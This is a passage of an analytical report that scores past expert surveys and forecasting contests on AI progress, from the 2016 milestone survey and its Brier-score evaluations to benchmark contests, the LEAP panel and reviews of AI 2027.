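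Language models have also been trained on far more mathematics than any person has read. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks from ergodic theory in the October solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A specialist in either problem might never have come across the trick.

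But the models of 2023 had also been trained on a great deal of text, so that training alone did not produce the proofs. OpenAI's Olympiad team told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and then let the model reason for hours instead of minutes. Larger training runs brought further gains. OpenAI began training the model behind the October results on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems.

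Mathematics suits this kind of training because a proof is either right or wrong. Checking proofs also makes rare successes useful. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. If a computer can check the proofs, the lab can keep any correct ones and discard the rest. Without a reliable check, the lab can't pick out a correct proof from thousands of wrong ones, so making many attempts is hardly more useful than making one.

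This is the main reason to doubt that the mathematics results are a guide to other fields. Williams suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. After the 2025 Olympiad, experts quoted by The Decoder questioned how far the results would generalize. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, and his colleagues acknowledged in their interview that many other tasks would be less clearly specified and harder to judge. One such task is choosing which theorems to prove, which is the part of the theorem milestone that remains unmet.

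But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. The Angry Birds milestone came late, even though the game gives an exact score after every level and a program can replay levels any number of times. The history essay milestone came almost three years early with no automatic check at all. The Olympiad proofs of 2025 were in ordinary prose and needed human graders. Checking probably explains how models got from good essays to the Riemann hypothesis in under four years, but reaching the starting point required general language models and a great deal of written mathematics to learn from. Laundry folding lacks a comparable record, and so, to some extent, does telephone banking, because banks don't publish their customers' calls.

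## Scoring the 2016 survey as a whole

The respondents' forecast for the Putnam was about 24 years too long, and their forecast for Angry Birds was at least four years too short. Judging the whole survey by counting how many milestones came early or late ignores how confident the respondents were. For example, a respondent who gave Angry Birds a 90 percent chance was much more wrong than one who gave it 51 percent, though both expected it to happen.

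### How the Brier score works

The Brier score takes confidence into account. For N forecasts it is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability of item i, and oᵢ is 1 if the item happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

For example, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question gave poker a 90 percent chance after 5.5 years. A machine met that milestone in time, so the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The same group gave Angry Birds a 50 percent chance after four years and 90 percent after six, or about 80 percent after 5.5 years by linear interpolation. No machine met that milestone, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The two scores average 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50 percent on both, even though the poker forecast was excellent.

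Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a worse expected score if they exaggerate. Someone who believes a milestone has an 80 percent chance can expect to score 0.16 by answering 80 percent, but 0.20 by answering 100 percent.

### Levermore's score

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) applied this measure to all 32 milestones. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years question was still three years away. By February 2023, the survey was about 6.5 years old. Since "feasible" meant that a lab could do the task within a year, he compared what labs had publicly done by then with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

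He judged that machines had met ten milestones and estimated by eye that the respondents had expected about nine. (Drawing straight lines between the published points gives 9.2.) The respondents' Brier score was 0.21. He then changed the forecasts in three ways to see whether the score would improve.

| Forecasts scored | Levermore's score | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 | |
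| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both) | Whether the respondents expected progress too soon overall |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 | Whether they expected it too late overall |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 | Whether they knew which milestones would come first |

All three changes made the score worse. Levermore concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate about both the general pace of progress and which areas would move fastest, though he called this only a slight reason to trust their other forecasts.

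The evidence about pace is weaker than it looks in the table. Applying his rounding rule to his published medians and verdicts reproduces the 0.21, but gives about 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. The original forecasts still score best, but by only about half the margin in the table.

The shuffle is even weaker, because Levermore made only one random draw. With his rounded probabilities, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the respondents did. They may have known something about the order of the milestones, but luck could explain their score. Giving every milestone a 29 percent chance, based only on the respondents' expectation of nine out of 32, would have scored 0.22. The respondents' opinions about individual tasks therefore barely improved their score.

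Nearly three quarters of their total penalty came from six milestones that machines met even though the rounded forecast gave each only a 10 percent chance. Five of the six involved speech, video, code or answering questions, and the sixth was explaining a machine's game moves. This fits Levermore's observation that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

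### How much depends on the judge

Levermore simplified the probabilities by rounding each down to the last forecast point that had passed, so he scored Angry Birds at 50 percent instead of 80. He thought this was unfair to the respondents. It was for milestones that machines had met, but it reduced the penalty for missed milestones, from 0.64 to 0.25 for Angry Birds. The two effects nearly cancel, and interpolating linearly between points instead of rounding gives an overall score of about 0.22.

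The verdicts on which milestones were met affect the score far more. Levermore made them himself and called the post quick work. His first version gave a score of 0.19. Scott Alexander disputed several of the verdicts in the comments on *Scoring forecasts*, and Levermore reversed two. He changed StarCraft II from met to unmet, which didn't change the score because a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. He also changed the item on a machine explaining its moves from unmet to met. Its rounded forecast was 10 percent, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the overall score by 0.025.

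Any other milestone with a 10 percent forecast, such as the history essay, would have the same effect. One commenter asked ChatGPT for the survey's essay on whaling, and a friend who taught history gave it five marks out of nine, a pass but not a high grade. Other commenters thought language models had already reached the standard. Counting the essay as met would have raised the score to 0.24.

Levermore was 90 percent confident that the true number of milestones met was between seven and 15. If all the mistaken verdicts were on milestones with a 10 percent forecast, the score could be from 0.14 to 0.34. That range is wider than the gap between the respondents' score and the score of any altered forecast, so the second decimal place means little.

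Judges also disagreed about what counted as feasible. In April 2020, AI Impacts' *Atari early* concluded that beating professional testers at all Atari games was more likely than not feasible. Three years later, Levermore marked that milestone unmet. He used public achievements as a substitute for feasibility, and accepted that this was harsh on the respondents. He roughly guessed that if top labs had made a serious attempt a year earlier, they would have had a 40 to 50 percent chance of managing two of these four milestones: Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' practice, laundry, and Go with limited training.

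Alexander published an assessment later in 2023. He counted 11 milestones as met, including the essay, and found six forecasts too early and six too late, an even split he called "just right". But all six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast had been forecast for 2026. Nine others forecast for that year had not yet arrived and could not count as late for another three years. The even split therefore made the respondents look more cautious than a fair count would have.

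### The count in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published scores for all 32 milestones since then. By the verdicts above, machines have now met 14. Of the 21 milestones whose pooled median dates have passed, 12 came early, six are overdue and three are unsettled. Of the other 11, machines have met two, the Putnam and the video item, and nine remain open.

If the respondents had been perfectly calibrated and the milestones independent, 12 or more of the 21 would have come early about a third of the time. If the three unsettled milestones also came early, the total would be 15, and 15 or more would happen about 4 percent of the time. But the evidence that sorting, factoid questions and explaining moves came early is weak. If those three don't count as early, the total falls to nine of 21, slightly less than half. The count therefore doesn't show a clear bias. It is also weaker evidence than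 21 independent tests would be, because the language milestones share causes.

The list has changed surprisingly little since Levermore's study. Translation, the history essay, all Atari games and the Putnam are new. GPT-4 met the first two in March 2023, weeks after his cutoff. The Atari result dates from 2020, so the disagreement there is about the wording. The Putnam is the only milestone on the list that machines have clearly met since spring 2023, though AI has improved enormously in that time.

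This is partly because language models had already met most of the milestones that suited them. Many of the remaining ones involve robots, games that no large lab is working on, or tests that nobody has held, such as a 5 km race against elite runners. Strict wording can also lower the count, as the theorem milestone shows. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. The October results make the case much less ambiguous, but the survey also required the machine to choose its own theorems.

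### Three ways to count the ten-year forecasts

The survey reached its ten-year mark in mid-2026, so the fixed-years answers can now be checked too. The two forms of question lead to quite different conclusions, and confusion about what to count exaggerates the difference.

Grace and colleagues reported that the respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, meaning that the pooled forecast gave each of those 20 at least an even chance by then. This is not a forecast that 20 would happen. If ten milestones each have a 50 percent chance, all ten count as expected in this sense, but the expected number to happen is five. Lowering each chance to 49 percent reduces the count from ten to zero, but the expected number only falls to 4.9.

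The expected number is the sum of the probabilities. This holds even if the milestones have a common cause, which affects only how far the actual number is likely to be from the expected one. The medians that AI Impacts published give these results.

| Answers used | Milestones at even odds or better within ten years | Expected number within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years | 16 | 12.9 |
| Pooled | 20 | About 16 |
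| Fixed-probabilities | 28 | 18.4 |

The pooled figure of 16 is estimated as the midpoint of the other two, because pooling averages the probabilities from both groups. All three expected numbers are approximate because they use median answers, which can be higher or lower than the average.

The fixed-probabilities row has the largest gap between the two columns. Fifteen of its 28 milestones reached 50 percent at exactly ten years, so they add 15 to the first column but 7.5 to the second. In the fixed-years row, the 16 milestones below even odds add nothing to the first column but account for 3.7 of the expected 12.9.

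Machines had publicly met 14 milestones by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities group expected 18, so it was somewhat too optimistic. The fixed-years group expected about 13 and was very slightly too cautious. The pooled forecast was two too high. Comparing 14 with 28 would wrongly suggest that respondents expected twice as much progress as there was, because 28 was not their expected number.

Some of these differences could be chance. Even if the milestones were independent, the actual number would typically differ from the expected number by two or three, and shared causes make larger differences more likely. Allowing a year between feasibility and demonstration, as Levermore does, would also reduce the fixed-probabilities figure by about two. The outcome fits the fixed-years answers better, but it doesn't rule out the others.

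The form of the question mattered much less when Levermore did his scoring. A commenter on his post suggested turning the fixed-years answers into earlier forecasts by assuming the same chance every year. If p is the ten-year probability, the probability after t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(t/10).

A milestone with a 50 percent chance in ten years would have about a 32 percent chance in 5.5 years. On this assumption, the fixed-years group expected 8.3 milestones by Levermore's date, close to the other group's 9.2. With Levermore's verdicts, the fixed-years answers score about 0.20, slightly better than the other group's, although the commenter expected them to score worse. The two groups' forecasts diverged after that date. The fixed-probabilities group expected about nine more milestones between 5.5 and ten years, and machines met only a few.

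### Too cautious and too hopeful at once

Comparing each milestone with its own forecast date sharpens the contrast, because changing the date can make an early event count as late.

| Medians used | Forecast dates passed by December 2026 | Met by the forecast date | Not met by then | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed-probabilities | 28 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

The respondents look too cautious on the pooled medians, where twice as many milestones came early as late, but too hopeful on the fixed-probabilities medians, where more came late than early. Only the forecast dates differ between the two rows. Pluribus beat professionals at poker in July 2019, seven months before the pooled date but a few weeks after the fixed-probabilities one. A machine-made Top 40 song is not due until late 2027 on the pooled median, but has been late since mid-2026 on the fixed-probabilities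 one. Five more milestones, including the race and Go with limited training, are still open on the pooled medians but late on the fixed-probabilities ones.

A writer could therefore cite the first row as evidence that experts underestimate AI, or the second as evidence that they overestimate it. The pooled row summarizes the survey better because it uses everyone's answers, even though it is a compromise between two groups who disagreed.

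Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that large effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of these forecasts, because an answer that changes with trivial details of the question can't be a reliable guide. The 2016 results support this argument. Changing the form of the question moved the expected number of milestones by more than five, more than the difference between either group's expected number and the actual number.

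The totals also hide errors that cancel out.

| Field | Milestones | Expected by mid-2026, fixed-years | Expected by mid-2026, fixed-probabilities | Publicly met by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots | 11 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Language, images, code and music | 18 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 10 |
| Mathematics and science | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 14 |

The fixed-years group's expected total was within about one milestone of the actual number because it overestimated progress in games and robots and underestimated progress in language. Levermore wasn't sure in 2023 whether that pattern would last, but it has. Both groups overestimated progress in games and robots, so the form of the question changes the size of that error but not its direction.

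### The scores after ten years

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises these errors even when the totals agree. At the ten-year mark, the fixed-years answers score 0.25 and the fixed-probabilities answers 0.30 if the three unsettled milestones count as unmet. If the three count as met, the scores are 0.27 and 0.30. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every milestone a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, which equals or beats the fixed-years score and clearly beats the fixed-probabilities score.

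Most of the penalty came from overconfidence. The fixed-probabilities group gave nine milestones at least a 90 percent chance of being met within ten years, so about eight should have been met. Machines met four: poker, sorting, factoid questions and grouping images. The other five were telephone banking, laundry, StarCraft II, Angry Birds and Atari after 20 minutes' practice. Those five account for more than 40 percent of the group's total penalty.

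Machines met eight of the nine milestones to which the fixed-years group gave exactly 50 percent, and the ninth, reading aloud, is unsettled. But they met only two of the seven to which the group gave more than 50 percent. Respondents who answered "50 percent" may have meant only "I don't know". The tasks that people felt unsure about included translation, Python code and answering questions, all of which language models later did well. The tasks they felt surer of were mostly games and physical work.

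These scores are for the median answers, not for individual experts. Grace and colleagues had hoped to use the milestones to judge how reliable each expert was, but each respondent saw only four, so a single lucky or unlucky forecast can dominate a respondent's score.

The scores also count only public demonstrations, whereas the respondents were forecasting feasibility. By mid-2026 a well-funded lab could very likely have met the 5 km race milestone, and could plausibly have met three more: Angry Birds, StarCraft II from video and Atari after 20 minutes' practice. If all four counted, the number met would rise to 18, almost exactly the number the fixed-probabilities group expected and five more than the fixed-years group expected. Both groups would then score about 0.23, slightly better than if they had given every milestone a 50 percent chance. Whether the respondents were too optimistic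 overall therefore depends heavily on a few games that no leading lab has seriously tried to win under the survey's conditions.

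## Later surveys and forecasting contests

The 2016 respondents had seen AlphaGo but no large language models, which may excuse many of their mistakes. Later forecasters had seen more progress, but they still underestimated by a wide margin how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Their forecasts in other areas were more mixed, and some expected too much, particularly from AI systems that write code.

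### The 2019 survey

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018 to forecast 18 of the 2016 milestones and four new ones (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They contacted 2,652 people, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Each milestone got about 37 answers on average.

The 2016 survey had asked when a task would be feasible, but Zhang and colleagues asked when somebody would achieve it and make the result public. Of the 18 dates, 13 moved earlier, even though the harder condition should have moved them later. The date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, the Putnam date moved 29.3 years earlier, and the theorem date 11.9 years earlier.

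The 2016 dates in this comparison were calculated differently from the pooled medians used so far. Grace and colleagues had averaged the respondents' probability curves, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the curves' two parameters, k and θ, and used those medians to draw a single curve. The new method, applied to the same 2016 answers, moves the bestseller milestone from 2049 to 2059, and the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games from spring 2025 to late 2033. Changing the method can therefore move a date about as much as three years of AI progress moved the theorem milestone.

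Two of the 2019 forecasts have clear outcomes; one was too late and the other too early. Respondents gave the Atari milestone an even chance by 2024, more than four years away, but DeepMind announced Agent57 about six months after they answered. They expected a program to beat the best Angry Birds players by late 2022, but in 2023 programs were still well behind average players. Respondents in both surveys expected the Angry Birds milestone soonest.

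Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of milestones forecast to arrive by the start of 2022 with the number that had. The 2016 answers implied 3.9, and they counted two, poker and Atari. The 2019 answers implied 1.65, and they counted one. Their count is stricter than this report's, which also includes Codex's Python code in August 2021 and, on weak evidence, the sorting network in 2020. Both forecasts were slightly too high, but their 95 percent ranges, one to seven and zero to four, were wide enough to fit almost any outcome.

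Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents. Only 84 replied, and 49 of them could be matched to their earlier answers, too few to show how their views on particular milestones had changed. On the broadest question, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, this group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that three more years of progress had led the same people to expect this sooner.

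### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran two more surveys, with 738 respondents in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In both, it went back to asking about feasibility and averaging the curves. Each task got around 250 answers in 2023, compared with 24 to 52 in 2016, so the results depend much less on who happened to answer each question.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, but forecasts for individual tasks changed only modestly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so the expected wait shrank by a little over two years. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier over the same period.

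Compared with 2016, however, the forecast dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Much of this shift, which appears to reverse the 2019 result, may come from the passage of time and the survey's method. If a task forecast for 2020 has not been achieved by 2023, its date has to move later. The fitted curves also start on the day of the survey, so even tasks that machines have already done get future dates. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, including any it thought machines had achieved. Pluribus had beaten professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2023 respondents' curve for poker could only reach 50 percent some time after October 2023. The later dates are therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about the remaining tasks.

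Some milestones in the 2022 survey were met within months. Whisper met the transcription milestone that September, seven weeks after the survey closed, and GPT-4 met the translation and essay milestones the following March. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the history essay as an example of an achievement that took months when researchers had expected years.

The dates forecast in 2016 for robots folding laundry and for AI beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes' practice had both passed by October 2023, and nobody has met either milestone so far. The 2023 respondents still thought each was more likely than not within ten years (by 2033), as they did for 33 of the 39 tasks on their list.

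The form of the question still affected forecasts in surveys with bigger samples. In 2023, the group given fixed probabilities expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years, while the group given fixed years expected this to take 34 years.

### Four benchmarks and a deadline

Surveys ask busy researchers for quick guesses. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, instead commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions used to compare AI systems) as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

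| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

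The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9 percent when they made their predictions, and Steinhardt, whose group had created MATH, had found their forecasts for later years surprisingly bold. They overestimated progress only on the altered images.

The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3 percent, on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too optimistic.

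Measuring the error in time avoids this problem. The 2021 forecasters expected a score of about 50 percent in June 2025, but it came three years earlier, after a little under a quarter of the time they had predicted. That fraction is close to the 0.28 for the 2016 Putnam forecast.

The 2021 forecasts of 21 percent for 2023, 31 percent for 2024 and 52 percent for 2025 were no better. The actual 2023 result was 69.6 percent. In May 2024, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics reached 91.1 percent, and by mid-2025 the best models were above 95 percent, leaving almost no room for improvement on the benchmark.

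People who forecast again in summer 2022, after the first surprise, did much better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result of 86.4 percent fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters also got MATH about right, but their typical forecast for MMLU was around 72.5 percent, and the result was again far outside their range.

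Steinhardt published the reasons for his forecasts. He expected better training on mathematics, better ways of prompting models to reason step by step, and perhaps larger models. Most of this happened, although he forgot that companies usually train larger models on more data. So he was right for mostly the right reasons, unlike Hsu in his forecast about Go.

### Experts against superforecasters

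The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked experts and superforecasters about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent. The model Minerva had already scored within five points of that. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had missed Minerva's release, perhaps for lack of time, and that the experts had heard about it.

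Both groups revised their forecasts by the autumn, and the experts' median for MATH in 2024 became 80 percent. In August 2023, before the questions had resolved, Steinhardt compared the revised forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts at the time. A result should have only a 5 percent chance of exceeding a forecast's 95th percentile, but Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50 percent chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts, the figures were 15 and 30 percent. Both groups therefore seemed to underestimate the chance of faster progress, the superforecasters more so.

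That comparison only set older forecasts against a newer one, but the groups ranked in the same order when the Forecasting Research Institute scored their forecasts for three benchmarks and the Olympiad gold medal against the outcomes. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts.

Steinhardt had expected the experts to do worse, because his colleagues' predictions in conversation were even more pessimistic than Hypermind's. He suggested that the experts who register forecasts may be unusually good at forecasting, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number and can win money. If he is right about effort, the casual remarks about Go that journalists collected in 2016 may make experts look worse than a contest would have.

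### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel, usually called LEAP, that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the great majority of the panel's forecasts are for far less AI progress than AI company leaders predict.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared some of its forecasts with events 14 months later. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

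| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
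| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The third question measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person.

The FrontierMath miss is the most striking because Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. He had expected a score of 97 percent in 2030, but scores got nearly that high in about 13 months instead of roughly five years. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. A score that doubles every six months goes from 10 percent to 40 percent in a year, but someone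 who sees it rise from 10 to 20 and adds another ten points will expect 30.

Forecasts about famous open problems were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The error is about −28 years, and the result took roughly 6 percent of the forecast time. Relative to the length of the forecast, this is one of the worst misses by any group of experts described here, even though these researchers had already seen GPT-4 and the first models trained to reason at length.

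The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This forecast has a decent Brier score of 0.16. But if the chance was the same every year, it was only about 6 percent a year, and the event happened within about a year. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict rapid progress of this kind. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

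Todd's review has the same bias as a tally of the 2016 milestones. He wrote in October 2026, before the deadlines for four of the five questions in the table, so on those four only forecasts that were too low could already have been proved wrong. His own prediction that revenue from frontier AI would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was probably too high, as he partly admits, but it was still unresolved. He also chose which questions to discuss and graded his own forecasts on several of them. These problems do not explain a score of 94 percent against a forecast of 32 percent, but they might make the smaller misses look more one-sided than they were.

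### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI advancing to superintelligence within three years and makes many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, so they had no obvious reason to grade it harshly.

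The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72 percent when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. Respondents to an AI Digest forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88 percent by the end of 2025 when the result was 81 percent.

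Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the survey's median forecast was mostly about right on benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. *AI 2027* also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion, but it had the company reaching a $500 billion valuation four months earlier than it did.

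Assessments of *AI 2027* have kept changing. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the relative pace to about 75 percent in July 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. They relied on a rough estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to three times. In February, the speed-up of research had been one of the measures on which progress lagged behind the scenario.

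Company leaders made some of the boldest short-term forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* generously took this to mean only Anthropic's own code, and still concluded after seven months that the forecast probably hadn't come true. *2025 in AI predictions* also judged it false. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025, and the same list counts this as correct, so his record is better than his remark about Schmidt suggests.

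Todd thinks the leaders' errors were small. He estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. At the upper end, that is three times as long as expected but only a year late, while the researchers who gave 2054 for a Millennium problem were wrong by almost three decades. Todd's estimate would be badly wrong for older predictions about driverless cars, and it covers only 18 months in which AI progress was unusually fast.

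Forecasters did well on wider economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large change in employment or national output by late 2026, and he finds none. These contests barely cover robots. The 2019 survey respondents gave an earlier date than the 2016 respondents for a robot assembling any LEGO set, and no robot has yet done it.

### Benchmark scores as evidence

One possible objection is that most of these contests measure the wrong thing, because labs compete to raise benchmark scores and a forecast about a benchmark is partly a forecast of how hard they will try. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions have leaked into the training data of many models. Reaching 50 percent on MATH was also a much less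 public event than beating Lee Sedol, and would have gone unnoticed outside the field.

The first part of this objection has some merit. Several of the 2016 milestones ran late because no large lab was trying to reach them, and a contest about benchmarks leaves such cases out. Forecasters who look too cautious about benchmarks that labs are working on might look too optimistic about other milestones. But a score can fall short of the forecast even when labs are paying attention, as happened in 2025 with SWE-bench Verified, which was among the most closely watched benchmarks that year.

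Benchmark scores predict real achievements better in some fields than in others. In mathematics, there was hardly any gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new, although Todd had expected one. Models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath in the same month that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company's results on 372 open problems followed within weeks. In telephone banking, models scored well on language tests long before banks had a system they could rely on.

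Contests also have a large advantage over collections of remarks because they count every forecast, including the boring ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 it had settled five. The one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four all overestimated AI progress, including Amodei's forecast about code and a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. A reader of that list would conclude that experts exaggerate, while a reader of the articles about AlphaGo would conclude the opposite, because both collections contain only predictions that somebody found worth repeating.

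Fixed wording helps too, but it doesn't settle every dispute. Soon after the 2023 MATH deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 percent. Commenters on Steinhardt's results disagreed over whether the score should count, since the human contests that supplied the benchmark's problems ban calculators. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could use only the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

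LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of events. The average expert answered 23 percent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a reader objected. The two measures differ because someone who gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance might have expected nearly the whole panel to agree in 2030 on whether it had happened.

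Organizers also must choose questions they can check on a fixed date, which favors questions about software with published scores. A forecaster who was far too optimistic about laundry-folding robots could therefore have done very well in nearly all of these contests.
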